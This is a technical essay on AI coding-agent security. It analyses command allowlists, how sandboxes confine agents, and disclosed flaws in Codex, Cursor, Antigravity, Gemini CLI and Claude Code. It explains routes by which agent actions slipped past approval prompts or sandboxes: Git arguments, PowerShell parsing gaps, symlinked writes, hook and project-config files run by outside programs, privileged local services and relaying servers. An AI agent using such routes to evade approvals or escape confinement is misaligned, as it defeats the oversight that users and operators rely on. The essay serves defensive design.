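The same weakness affected a list that OpenAI wrote for Codex CLI, its command-line coding agent. The list contained commands considered safe enough to run without approval, including a Git command normally used to display information. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that this command could have other effects when the agent supplied certain arguments. The policy layer accepted the command by name, without modelling what those arguments or Git itself might do. OpenAI patched the flaw in version 0.95.0, so uses of Git that can write or destroy data no longer skip the approval check.

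Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for agents, and their article on findings in four products also promotes monitoring. But this finding has independent support, because OpenAI changed the product and, according to Cohen and colleagues, paid a reward for a high-severity bug.

Codex had an earlier error of this kind. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, versions before 0.9.0 automatically approved a text-search program even when the command included options that should have required a check. Correcting the entry for the search program did not fix the handling of Git. Each program on a list of names needs its own study, and may need another when it gains a new option.

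OpenAI now describes the rule in terms of effects. In the cautious mode described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex automatically runs only reads known to be safe and requires approval for commands that can change the computer's state or cause other programs to run. This better describes what an operator wants, although Codex still has to infer the effects from the command before running it.

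### What rules on arguments, folder and configuration add

Cohen and colleagues recommend judging the whole invocation, including the command's arguments, working directory, the configuration it will use and its possible side effects. Checking each of these catches some cases that checking only the command's name would allow.

A rule that checks arguments can allow a Git command when it only displays output and refuse it when an option makes it write a file. But people can write the same request in many ways. Anthropic calls such patterns "fragile" and gives the example of a rule meant to let a download program contact only GitHub. The rule does not match if an option comes before the address, if the address uses HTTPS instead of HTTP, or if the command keeps the address in a variable. In an allowlist, a missed match only causes an unnecessary permission request. However, even when the rule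 matches, the server at the permitted address may redirect the program to a different one.

To check arguments, the policy layer has to divide the line into commands and arguments exactly as the shell will. Claude Code splits lines that contain several commands and requires each part to qualify. It also removes certain wrappers, such as a time limit in front of `npm test`, before it compares the rest with its rules. Any difference between how the policy layer and the shell parse a line is a possible gap. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) records such a gap in Codex, which interpreted a piece of syntax in Microsoft's PowerShell differently from the shell itself. As a result, Codex classed some commands that write files as safe and ran them without asking for approval. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.131.0 of the command-line product. Anthropic had earlier corrected mistakes in how Claude Code's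 read-only check parsed shell commands, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025).

One precaution is to ask the user whenever the parser fails. Claude Code does this, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. But this works only if the parser detects its own failure, and in the PowerShell case Codex reached a wrong answer without detecting a failure.

The working directory matters because a program may find different settings in different folders. Claude Code lets an agent change to another folder within the project or run read-only Git commands without approval. It requires approval when one line does both, because Git might run the new folder's hooks. A permission list that checks each command name separately cannot express this rule.

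Configuration is harder, because it may run to many files, and reading them all before each command would amount to a partial simulation of the program. A designer can instead stop the agent from changing them. In the default mode for local work, Codex makes the project's Git folder read-only, along with the folder that holds Codex's own project settings. The agent then cannot alter Git's project settings between the approval and the next use of Git. (Settings that were harmful before the agent arrived remain in place.)

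The effects of `npm test` depend on the package file, the tests and the project's code, which are the files the agent is there to edit. A policy layer could store a fingerprint of these files when the user approves the command and require approval again after any change. But if the agent edits code and reruns the tests every few minutes, the user would soon be approving the command nearly as often as before.

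### Where a list of names is good enough

Without a short list of allowed command names, a person often has to approve every command. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, which covers the agents in the Visual Studio Code editor, warns that people who approve commands repeatedly may pay less attention to what they approve. A list removes many of these requests, and the policy layer only has to compare text, which takes far less time than analysing a script or running it elsewhere first. The operator can also read the whole list and predict which commands will run. In Claude Code, a team can keep its rules in the project's version history, so that colleagues share them and can examine any change.

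A list of commands allowed as read-only is most reliable for programs with no option or setting that can write a file, start a program or open a connection. The basic commands for listing a folder and counting lines come close to this. Claude Code accepts unquoted file patterns in commands whose every option is read-only, since the command still can't do any of these things, whatever the pattern expands to. A read-only command can still display a file of passwords, so an operator who cares about secrets also needs a rule on paths.

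A list of command names also helps prevent accidents. An agent that proposes a deletion by mistake will probably write it in the usual form, and a rule against that form will stop it. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe rules on command text as guardrails against accidents that offer no security against a determined subprocess. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Both descriptions fit the flaws in Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, where someone who could influence the agent had a reason to look for an unusual form of a command.

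Mistakes in the list of known-safe commands do less harm if a sandbox independently limits what a command can do. The PowerShell flaw in Codex let commands skip approval, but the file-system sandbox stayed on and could still block writes outside the permitted folders. In Codex versions before 0.136.0, however, Backslash Security reports that classing a command as known to be safe was enough to let it skip both approval and the file-system sandbox. A command that displays files could then read one that an administrator had made off limits.

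An operator could reasonably keep the short entry `npm test`, but turn off the network and confine writes to the project folder while the tests run. The tests could still damage the project's files, which the user can often restore from the version history. They could also leave a file in the project that a program outside the sandbox later runs.

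## File writes that cause effects later

A file that a test run leaves behind has no further effect until some program reads it. Its effect then depends on which program reads it, when, and with what permissions. For example, a person may read three commands that an agent saves in a notes file, but if the agent saves them in the project's editor settings, the editor may run them when someone next opens the project. The commands would run with the editor's permissions, so an agent confined to one folder can cause effects anywhere in the user's account.

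The earlier definition of E_h, the set of effects within the horizon h, can include this. Suppose a command c writes content x to a file f. Let R(f,s) be the host components that will act on f before the next check, and let D_r(x,s) be the effects that a component r then has because of x. Then

E_h(c,s) = {change to f} ∪ ⋃ D_r(x,s), taken over every r in R(f,s)

If a reader writes further files, D_r also includes the effects of those writes. A policy layer that checks a file-writing tool receives f and x. It usually has no information about R, which depends on what the user has installed, or about D_r, which depends on how each of those programs works.

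### Programs that read what the agent writes

| Reader | When it acts | Whose authority it has | What a changed file can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build tool | Someone builds, installs or tests the project | The account that starts the build | Commands in the build file run |
| Editor extension | Someone opens the folder, or the extension looks for language tools | The user's | The extension runs a program from the project |
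| Version-control hook | Someone commits, merges or switches versions | The user's | The hook's script runs |
| Scheduler | At a set time | The owner of the scheduled job, sometimes an administrator | A changed script runs after the agent has finished |
| File watcher | Moments after a save | The account that started the watcher | A server reloads and runs the new code |
| Synchronisation client | Moments after a save | The user's, including the login to a storage service | The contents leave the computer |

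With a build tool, a person usually starts the build and expects it to run the project's code, but may not realise that the agent has changed the build file. Editor extensions require less action from the user. Cohen and colleagues give as examples Python extensions that search for an interpreter and Git integrations that scan a project. To the user, these searches and scans look like the editor reading files, but they can run a program.

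A scheduler can put a long delay between a file write and its effect. Suppose a job runs a clean-up script every night at two o'clock under an administrator's account. In the afternoon, an agent with permission to edit the script corrects a date format and accidentally changes which folder the script empties. Eleven hours later, the scheduler runs the script and deletes files that the agent had no permission to delete. By then the agent's session is over, and its log contains one successful edit.

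The harness can itself be the host component. Claude Code can load a plug-in from a local folder, and it reloads and runs the plug-in's code when a file there changes. Anthropic therefore lists such folders among the places where writes need special treatment.

Synchronisation clients differ from the other readers in the table because they only copy the file. A rule against writing scripts or settings would not prevent the copying, since these clients also copy ordinary text documents.

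### A report in a synchronised folder

By default, OpenAI's Codex lets the agent write in its workspace and keeps network access off. Suppose an operator applies a similar policy to an agent that summarises customer complaints, and the workspace is inside a folder that a sync client copies to online storage.

1. The agent proposes to write a report in the workspace. The policy layer classes the call as a file write, finds that the path is permitted, and allows it.
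2. The harness writes the file. A sandbox would also permit this, because the path is inside the workspace.
3. The operating system notifies every program that has registered for changes in that folder. One of them is the synchronisation client, which started when the user logged in.
4. The client reads the report with the user's permissions.
5. The client sends the contents to the storage service, perhaps over a connection it opened hours earlier.
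6. The service copies the report to the user's other devices and to anyone who shares the folder.

Only the synchronisation client connected to the network, so a network log limited to the agent, the harness and the agent's commands would be empty.

The ban on network access did not affect any of these steps. The policy layer applies its rules when the model makes a tool call, and the only call was a file write. A sandbox's network limit covers the agent's commands and the processes they start, which do not include the client. A firewall on the computer may have checked the client's connection, but it would have allowed the connection because the user installed the client to upload files.

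Whether the upload matters depends on why the operator banned network access. If the operator wanted to keep the complaints on the computer, the policy failed even though every component followed it. If the operator wanted to keep the agent from reading text written by strangers, the policy may have failed at that too, because the client also downloads changes. When someone who shares the folder edits a document, the new version appears in the workspace, where the agent can read it.

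An operator could tell the policy layer that a write to this folder causes an upload, but the ban on network access would block every write there and the agent could not do its job. Pausing the client only delays the upload until someone restarts the client. Deleting the report after the upload may not help either, since storage services often keep earlier versions. It's simpler to put the workspace in a folder that no client copies and have a person move the finished report. The operator still has to find out which folders are copied, since some computers synchronise the desktop and documents folders from the day they are set up.

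### Seven findings in four coding agents

The upload did not require an attacker, but Cohen and colleagues examined what an attacker could do with the same kind of gap in the July 2026 study that included the Codex Git flaw. They spent several months studying Cursor, Codex, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity. They describe seven ways to get past the products' limits and sort the causes into four classes.

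| Class of failure | Product | What the product permitted | What followed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox built on a denylist | Antigravity | Operating-system features missing from the list | Code ran outside the sandbox | Google lowered the severity |
| Project settings that work as code | Antigravity | A write to the editor's task settings | The editor later ran the task | Google lowered the severity |
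| Project settings that work as code | Cursor | A write to a hook configuration | Cursor ran commands from it | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Project settings that work as code | Cursor | A change to the project's Python environment | An editor extension ran the changed file | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Project settings that work as code | Cursor | A write to Git settings in an unusual place | The editor's Git integration started a program | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
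| Commands judged safe by name | Codex | A Git command that normally displays information | Side effects without approval | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Privileged local service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Contact with the service | The service did what the agent could not | Fixed |

Four of the seven findings involve deferred effects, in which the agent wrote a file it had permission to write and a program outside the sandbox acted on it. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers have used such files for years to tell their machines how to build, test and launch a project. The practice rested on the assumption that people wrote the files and others reviewed them.

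The public records of two Cursor flaws show how hard it is for one vendor to list every program that reads the files an agent can write. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), Cursor could run hook commands from a project settings file without asking the user specifically about them. An agent could create that file, and Cursor would run the commands when the agent's turn ended. The file used a Claude Code format that Cursor also reads, so a designer who protected only Cursor's own settings would have missed it.

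In the Python flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* (2026), Cursor's sandbox on macOS let the agent change a file in the project's Python environment, and Microsoft's Python extension then ran that file outside the sandbox with the user's permissions. Both components were behaving normally, since a sandboxed agent needs to write project files and a Python extension needs to find Python. The flaw came from combining them, and Cursor's developers had to address it although they had not written the extension.

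We cannot tell from this study how often agents' sandboxes fail, because Cohen and colleagues were looking for failures and do not say how many attempts found none. They also reproduced the problems themselves and do not report attacks on real users. But similar failures turned up in products from three companies, and the vendors fixed five of the seven. The pattern therefore seems unlikely to come from one team's carelessness.

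### When the approval prompt names the wrong file

Many assistants ask the user to approve a change before making it. This could stop a harmful write even if the policy layer missed it, but only if the user can tell from the approval prompt what will change.

Wiz, which sells cloud security products, published *GhostApproval* on 8 July 2026. The company tested six assistants on a project in which an apparently ordinary file was a link to a file outside the project. In all six, editing the link could change the outside file, but the assistants differed in what they showed the user.

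| Assistant | What the user saw | Response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Fixed |
| Antigravity | A prompt with the link's path | Fixed |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged, with no fix reported |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Report rejected, though newer versions resolve links |
| Cursor | A proposed edit under the link's name | Fixed |
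| Windsurf | Buttons to accept or reject, after the write | Acknowledged, with no fix reported |

In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the user approved one path and the agent wrote to another. In Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf, even an accurate prompt would have come too late. An undo button can restore a file's old contents, but it can't reverse what another program did after reading the new ones.

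The write through the link was immediate, but much of the danger came later. Wiz's target files included some that control who may log in to the computer and some that a shell reads when it starts, so a single change could give an attacker lasting access. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw outside the research.

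The vendors' advisories attribute similar results to different mistakes. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports that the software behind Amazon Q Developer did not check whether a link led outside the folder the user had trusted. AWS added the check in version 1.69.0 of that software.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor checked where a path really led before writing to it, but if that check failed, it wrote to the original path without asking for approval. An agent acting for an attacker could make the check fail. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0. When a path can't be resolved, it is safer to ask the user, as it is with a command that the policy layer cannot parse.

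### The dispute over trusted folders

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report because it considered the case outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist. According to Wiz, Anthropic's reasons were that Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a folder before a session starts there, and that the user in this case had also approved the edit.

This position has some merit. Someone who downloads and builds a hostile project can lose control of their computer even without an AI agent. A coding tool has to run project code to be useful and cannot guarantee that the code is harmless, so the user has to decide whose projects to trust.

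But trusting a folder doesn't obviously include trusting changes outside it. Anthropic's documentation calls the limit on writes outside the starting folder a "clear security boundary" and says crossing it requires explicit permission. The user in Wiz's test gave permission to edit a file inside the folder, so the disagreement is partly about whether permission for the link's name also covers the file it points to.

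Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information. Its researchers call consent "formally present but substantively empty" if the prompt names a harmless project file and the agent changes a sensitive one. They add that the correct information was available. In the Claude Code test, the model's reasoning identified the file as a link to a settings file, but the prompt contained only the link's name.

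The earlier test for a modelling gap also applies here, with the user in place of the policy layer. It asks whether the user would have decided differently if the description had been exactly right. Someone who trusted the project might well have refused on seeing a path to their login settings. Wiz has the stronger argument because the prompt omitted the one fact most likely to change the decision. That argument shows only that the tool should describe its own writes correctly, not that it must detect every malicious project.

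Newer versions of Claude Code resolve links and warn the user. Anthropic told Wiz that the warning came from an internal review and shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz submitted its report, but Wiz's table lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Neither company explains the discrepancy, though the early warning may have covered only some links or some kinds of prompt.

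Google accepted Pillar's two Antigravity findings as valid security vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because they were difficult to exploit, since an attacker would need to trick the user or have them trust a project containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google did not patch them. It also reported Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned project is exactly the everyday risk these agents bring.

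Google's argument is about how likely an attack is, while Anthropic's is about who is responsible for preventing it. Google's estimate could be right, and neither side has published figures on how often developers open hostile projects. But Google's responses are hard to reconcile, because it fixed the flaw that Wiz reported in Antigravity, which also depended on a malicious project.

AWS was stricter about trust. The same advisory that covered the link problem also covered commands in a project's configuration files, which could run automatically when the user opened the project. The commands could run only if the user had chosen to trust the project, but AWS still treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it. Vendors disagree about what trusting a project allows, so users can hardly be expected to know. Datadog Security Labs found that trusting a project in Codex or Claude Code could let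 the project's code run before the user typed a first request.

### Protected configuration paths

A direct remedy is to treat certain files as sensitive even when they are inside a folder the agent may edit. Anthropic publishes a list of protected paths for Claude Code, which includes Git's settings, the settings folders of several editors, the files shells read on starting, and configuration for package managers, build tools and hook managers. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code never automatically approves writes to these paths, except in a mode that skips permission checks and in planning sessions where that mode is available. Otherwise, a person or a second model reviews the write, depending on the mode. An ordinary settings-file rule that allows edits does not override this protection.

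A list of protected paths is useful only if the software checks it against the path a write actually reaches. Claude Code resolves links before it checks. If the agent requests an unprotected path that leads to a protected one, Claude Code asks the user, even in modes where the second model would normally decide. This covers links to the files that shells read at startup, which were among Wiz's targets. The list does not include Wiz's main example, the file that controls who may log in to the computer. But in the mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code does not automatically approve a write that leads outside its working folders.

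OpenAI's products include similar protection. Codex makes the Git folder read-only, and an example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes a folder of development environment settings read-only but lets the agent write to the rest of the project.

This kind of protection interferes with some normal work. Recording a change in Git, called a commit, requires writing to the Git folder. OpenAI's *feat*, the change to Codex that first made that folder read-only on macOS, came with a note that ordinary commits would fail until the user gave permission. This matters little if an agent commits once at the end of a task, but it becomes a nuisance if the agent is supposed to commit after every step.

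A larger weakness is that a list of protected paths is a denylist, which may be missing an entry, as Cursor's was for Git. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), versions before 2.5 did not properly protect Git's settings and hooks. An agent could write to them, and Git would run the result outside the sandbox the next time something triggered it. Cursor released a fix in February 2026. Cohen and colleagues later found that Git could keep its settings somewhere Cursor's path rules did not cover, and version 3.0.0 fixed that too.

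A designer also cannot protect every file that leads to execution. Claude Code's list contains npm's settings file but not the package file that holds a project's test command, presumably because coding agents often have to edit package files. They also have to edit tests, build scripts and the program itself. A list of configuration files would not have prevented the upload of the complaints report either, because the report was not a configuration file.

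### Approval for files that other programs execute

Cohen and colleagues recommend explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes something that makes the host act automatically, such as an editor task or a hook. This goes beyond correcting the path in the prompt, because a user who sees the true path of an editor's settings file may still not realise that the change will make the editor run a program. A better prompt would read, for example, "This change makes your editor start a program each time you open the project."

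To write that sentence, the policy layer needs information missing from R and D_r about which program reads the file and what that program will do. A developer can supply this by hand for a few well-known files. For the rest, the policy layer could warn about every file that might start a program, but in a software project, that includes many of the files the agent writes. The user would soon face the repeated approval requests that the allowlist was supposed to prevent.

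A program can also request approval later, when it is about to act on the file. Datadog Security Labs reports that Codex now requires the user to review hooks before it runs them. Unlike approval at the time of the write, this review doesn't depend on predicting what the file will cause, because the program that requests it also runs the hook. It also covers the hook whether the agent wrote it with its file tool, a script wrote it during a test, or it arrived with the project. If the approval is tied to the hook's exact contents, changing the hook later voids the approval.

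A check like this guards only against effects caused by the program that includes it. Datadog Security Labs also found that once a user had trusted a folder in Codex, a hostile project could start a program through other project configuration, without declaring a hook. Editors, build tools and schedulers would each need their own checks. Many predate AI agents, and their developers have no particular reason to distrust a file in the user's own project.

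### Records of which files the agent wrote

A designer can record which files the agent wrote instead of predicting which files are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues suggest distinguishing files by whether they came from the user, the project's original contents or the agent. A monitor outside the sandbox would record each write by the agent's processes, each time another program opened one of those files, and any program that started as a result. Their company's product follows this design.

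The main advantage of the record is that nobody has to know in advance which configuration files matter. In the Python case, a monitor could connect the agent's change with the extension that ran the file, even if the monitor's developers had never heard of that extension. For the synchronised report, it could note that the agent had written the file and that the client had read it before sending data. Cohen and colleagues also argue that the record fills a gap in logging on developers' machines. An operator can log the step that uses the agent's work when it runs on a build server, but on a developer's computer a local program can pick up the file microseconds after the agent writes it, and by default nothing records the connection.

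That speed makes prevention difficult, because by the time a record shows what happened, the report may already have left the computer. To stop the upload, the system would have to hold the client's read until something approved it, and delaying every read of an agent-written file could disrupt ordinary programs.

The record also becomes less informative as the agent writes more of the project. If an agent has written most of a project, nearly every build will execute agent-written files, and an alert on each build would be useless. The monitor then has to distinguish expected executions from surprising ones, which requires some of the knowledge about readers that the record was meant to make unnecessary. Cohen and colleagues say that all the escapes in their study produced the sequence their product records, but they publish no figures for false alarms or missed harmful cases.

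Sharing a file can also separate it from the record of an agent's changes. If a user commits a script that an agent edited and a colleague downloads it, the colleague's computer has no record that an agent was involved, unless the version history carries one. The agent may have changed only one line of a script that a person wrote, and a single mark on the whole file doesn't show which line. A record of requested paths can also mark the wrong file. In Wiz's test, the project included a link, and the agent changed the file that the link pointed to.

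Cohen and colleagues also recommend running helper programs, where possible, under the same limits as the agent. An extension that looks for Python could then run a file the agent had altered without giving that file access to the rest of the user's account. This would suit many editor extensions and build tools, but not the synchronisation client, which needs network access.

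## How sandboxes limit effects that no rule names

A sandbox can limit an effect that nobody predicted. When a program tries to open a file or a connection, the operating system checks whether that process may reach that file or address, whatever command started it. In the spreadsheet example, the policy layer had to judge a Python script by a command line that contained no address. The sandbox's check happens later, when the script tries to open the connection, and can block it even if nobody knew the script would try.

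### Why the limits hold for any command

The harness sets the limits before a command starts. The command's process cannot remove them, and every process it starts inherits them. When `npm test` starts a shell, a test runner and a browser, all of them have the same limits as npm.

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, explains in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that attackers often use a permitted tool to run a restricted one, because a harness cannot control the programs that a tool call starts. The team considers this the main reason to enforce limits in the operating system.

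In the notation used earlier, let A be the set of effects that the sandbox permits, and let E_own(c,s) be the effects that command c's own processes cause directly. If the sandbox works, then for every c and s

E_own(c,s) ⊆ A

The policy layer can therefore use M(c) = A for every sandboxed command. This over-approximates the command's effects, but it is much more useful than listing everything a program could do on an unrestricted computer, because the sandbox has made A small. The operator only has to decide whether every effect in A is acceptable. If so, the policy layer can allow a sandboxed command without working out what it does. This is why Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking for permission. Anthropic states that the boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

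A can still include serious damage. If commands are allowed to write to the project folder, one of them could delete everything in it. The formula also leaves out effects that a command causes through programs outside the sandbox.

### The controls that make up a sandbox

File rules limit which files a process can read, write or run. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a process give up access to all files outside certain folders. The kernel then applies that restriction whenever the process or its descendants try to open a file. It checks the file it is about to open rather than a path that another program resolved earlier, which avoids the race condition the Janus programmers faced.

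A system-call filter, such as Linux's seccomp, limits what a process can ask the kernel to do. A seccomp filter can block every attempt to make a network connection, but it can't allow some addresses and block others. It receives only the raw numbers passed with the call, and if one of these is a pointer to a network address or a file path, the filter can't read what it points to, so it is better suited to broad bans than to detailed rules.

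Namespaces change what a process can find. A process in its own network namespace has a separate set of network connections, which may be empty. A process in its own mount namespace has a separate arrangement of folders, which may include a temporary copy of some files. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex sets these up with a Linux program called bubblewrap. Codex makes the entire file system read-only, then makes the workspace writable. In the strictest network setting, a command cannot reach any server, even one on the same computer.

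On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Apple's Seatbelt, which restricts a process and its descendants with a profile of rules on files, network use and other operations.

A virtual machine runs a second operating system with its own kernel. Commands inside it make their system calls to that kernel, and they can reach the host computer's files only if someone shares those files with the virtual machine. With the other controls, commands use the host's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may expose the whole computer. Anderson's definition of a reference monitor requires complete verification, and modern kernels are far too large for that. NVIDIA's red team recommends a separate kernel but does not make it mandatory.

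A network proxy is a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on a command's behalf. If the sandbox closes every other route, the proxy can permit some destinations and refuse the rest.

These controls have different effects on the Python script's connection.

| Control | What happens to the connection |
|---|---|
| Landlock, with file rules only | The script connects |
| seccomp filter that refuses network calls | The kernel returns an error |
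| Empty network namespace | The script finds no route to the server |
| Seatbelt profile that bans network use | The kernel returns an error |
| Virtual machine | The script connects unless the machine has no network or something outside it blocks the address |
| Proxy, with other routes closed | The proxy refuses if the server isn't on its list |

Claude Code on Linux combines a network namespace with a proxy. If the library that checks for updates uses the proxy, the proxy compares the server's name with a list of allowed domains, which is empty at first. In its ordinary modes, Claude Code then asks the user about the new domain, but the operator can have it refuse instead. If the library tries to bypass the proxy, the connection fails because there is no route. Under Codex's default settings the network is off, so the connection fails whether or not the library uses a proxy. A well-written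 library would carry on without the update, and the script would still summarise the spreadsheet.

### Denying by default

A sandbox contains an unpredicted effect only if it blocks everything its rules do not cover. The earlier case for allowlists over denylists is stronger here because operating systems keep gaining features, and a denylist leaves each new one open to the agent until someone adds a rule. One of the Antigravity findings had this cause, and The Next Web describes denylists as unable to keep up with the operating system.

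Few sandboxes deny everything by default, since most programs cannot start without reading their libraries. Claude Code's sandbox denies network access and any writes outside a few folders, but it lets commands read almost the whole computer. They can read files of passwords and access keys unless the operator lists those files as blocked, and Anthropic supplies no such list. The read-only file system that Vaughan describes in Codex also leaves files readable.

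Blocking network access makes it less dangerous for a command to read a key, because the command cannot send the key directly to an outside server. But whatever the command prints goes back to the harness, which usually sends it to the company that runs the model. An operator who wants to keep a file from that company also has to restrict which files commands can read.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

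NVIDIA's red team is mainly concerned with prompt injection, and it considers three controls mandatory.

- **Block network connections except to known-good destinations.** An attacker could use an open connection to control the computer or to take secrets from it. Developers' computers often hold many access keys, sometimes in the project folder itself.
- **Block writes outside the workspace.** Some files there run automatically, such as those a shell reads when it starts. Others determine where programs send data, or hold the programs that a user runs every day.
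- **Block writes to configuration files, wherever they are.** Hooks and extension settings often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can leave it. A harmful hook in a shared project can also affect everyone who copies the project.

According to NVIDIA, these controls together block the simple attacks that the team has observed, but the guide does not give the number of attacks or any test results. It also leaves out harm from an agent's honest mistakes, which it treats as the user's responsibility. The controls would still stop some accidents, such as a deletion outside the workspace.

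The team recommends that an organisation ban access to certain critical files, with no user override. Only the user should be able to change the agent's configuration, by editing it manually, and the editor should not offer an option to approve such a change by the agent. The agent can otherwise read and write freely inside the workspace. Outside it, an allowlist can permit specific operations that a task needs, and a person decides about everything else case by case. The team considers rules on command names mostly redundant once these limits are in place, though they may help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

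The guide also advises against letting one approval cover later actions that would break the sandbox's limits. Claude Code instead lets a user approve a new domain for the rest of the session or permanently. NVIDIA does accept lasting lists of permitted destinations, so the disagreement is partly about who writes them. An administrator preparing a list in advance is more likely to consider what else each destination makes possible than a user who wants a stalled command to finish.

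### Claude Code, Codex and OpenShell

The documentation for Claude Code (October 2026) and Codex (June 2026) describes similar mechanisms with different defaults.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Processes covered | Shell commands and what they start | Commands from the model and what they start |
| Writable by default | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders |
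| Network | Proxy with an initially empty list of domains | Off |
| Read-only exceptions inside the writable folders | Agent, editor and shell settings; Git hooks and configuration | The Git folder; agent settings |
| Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows | Only within WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment | Native sandbox, or WSL2 |

Codex started using bubblewrap on Linux fairly recently. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described it as using Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. Vaughan now lists Landlock as a fallback.

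Both products protect their own settings because a command that edited them might expand access the next time the product starts. Claude Code's sandbox allows no exceptions for individual protected paths, which is close to NVIDIA's advice, but it covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in file tools follow the permission rules described earlier, under which a person or a second model can approve writes to those paths.

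Turning on the network in Codex gives commands unrestricted access to outside servers unless the user also turns on its proxy. According to OpenAI, the proxy blocks all external destinations except those the user allows, and deny rules always override allow rules.

Claude Code's sandbox also does not cover hooks, helper programs or local MCP servers (programs that give the agent more tools), all of which run with the user's full access. If an operator wants one boundary around everything, Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox software it publishes separately.

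NVIDIA's OpenShell, an open-source program that runs agents in a sandbox, is designed to wrap the whole agent in this way. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, Claude Code and Codex can run in it without modification. NVIDIA argues that the final control should be outside the agent because the agent can reach its own built-in protections.

An OpenShell policy has four kinds of rules. File rules, enforced with Landlock, confine the agent to listed paths. Process rules use seccomp and an account without administrator rights to stop the agent from gaining privileges. Network rules permit only approved destinations, and inference rules control which servers receive the agent's requests to language models. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell fixes the file and process rules when it creates the sandbox, but an operator can change the network and inference rules while the agent runs.

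OpenShell logs each decision to allow or deny access, along with the destination, program and reason. The log would show the Python script's attempted connection, which Agentao doesn't record. But NVIDIA's descriptions of OpenShell, its own product, include no measurements of how many harmful effects it stops or how many legitimate commands it breaks.

### Programs outside the sandbox

Sealing off a program while letting it do useful work was a problem long before AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to any program except its caller. He proposed that any program the confined one calls must be either trusted or confined too. Forbidding such calls altogether would remove many of the routes for passing information, but it is impractical because programs depend on one another.

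He also considered how a program might leak information. It could store the information in a file, include it in a legitimate output such as the bill for a paid service, or use a covert channel, meaning something that nobody intended for communication. For instance, a program could vary its use of the processor, and another program could read a message from the resulting changes in the computer's speed.

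Agent sandboxes can fail simply because they miss an indirect route to a resource. Garfinkel's sandbox, Janus, guarded the usual ways of opening files, but a program could also reach them through another program, such as a background service that looks up user accounts. A user who let a sandboxed program contact this service could unintentionally expose sensitive parts of the system. Two sandboxed processes can also leak a secret together while each follows its own policy, if one may read secrets and the other may use the network, even though neither has both permissions. Garfinkel considers finding all these indirect routes one of the main difficulties in building such a tool.

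A sandbox also has its own model. A single rule that permits contact with a service may allow everything the service will do on request. If the sandbox's rules leave out those further effects, it has a modelling gap like the policy layer's. This gap is different from a software flaw that lets the agent escape.

Some effects that no rule names happen later, when host components run or upload the agent's files. A virtual machine does not prevent these effects if the workspace is a folder it shares with the host.

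Sandboxes can also fail to limit what an agent does through a privileged local service. The July 2026 study found that sandboxed agents in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could contact a local service that had more access to the computer than they did. This was a modelling gap, because the sandbox and the service both worked as designed, but the sandbox's rules did not account for what the service could do.

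Blocking network access does not necessarily stop a sandboxed command from reaching other programs on the same computer. Programs often communicate through Unix sockets, which can appear in the file system and remain reachable from an empty network namespace. On Linux, Claude Code blocks these sockets only if the user has installed the optional seccomp filter. The equivalent on macOS is a system for sending instructions between applications, which Claude Code's sandbox blocks by default. If the user allows it, a sandboxed command can start other applications outside the sandbox.

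Sharing more folders with a virtual machine increases what the agent can reach if another control fails. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), Anthropic's desktop agent shared a Mac's whole disk with its virtual machine, and a flaw in that machine's kernel could let the agent open files the user had not connected. The flaw broke the virtual machine's isolation, but sharing only the connected folders would have limited the damage. Anthropic closed the vulnerability report without a fix, but newer versions of the agent run in the cloud by default.

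Allowing a network destination may also permit more than the operator expects. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the name of the server a program requests and does not inspect encrypted contents. If an operator allows a whole code-hosting site so the agent can download a library, the agent may also be able to upload data to a stranger's account there. Anthropic warns that such broad permissions can let data out, and that a program may sometimes reach an unlisted server by misreporting the server's name.

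The permitted server may also pass data on. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an approved server could relay data from Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, to an unapproved server. This was a modelling gap: the sandbox followed its rules by contacting only the approved server, but the rules did not cover what that server did next. No patch to a single kernel or program obviously fixes such a gap. The researchers said Vercel had told them it needed time to find a solution.

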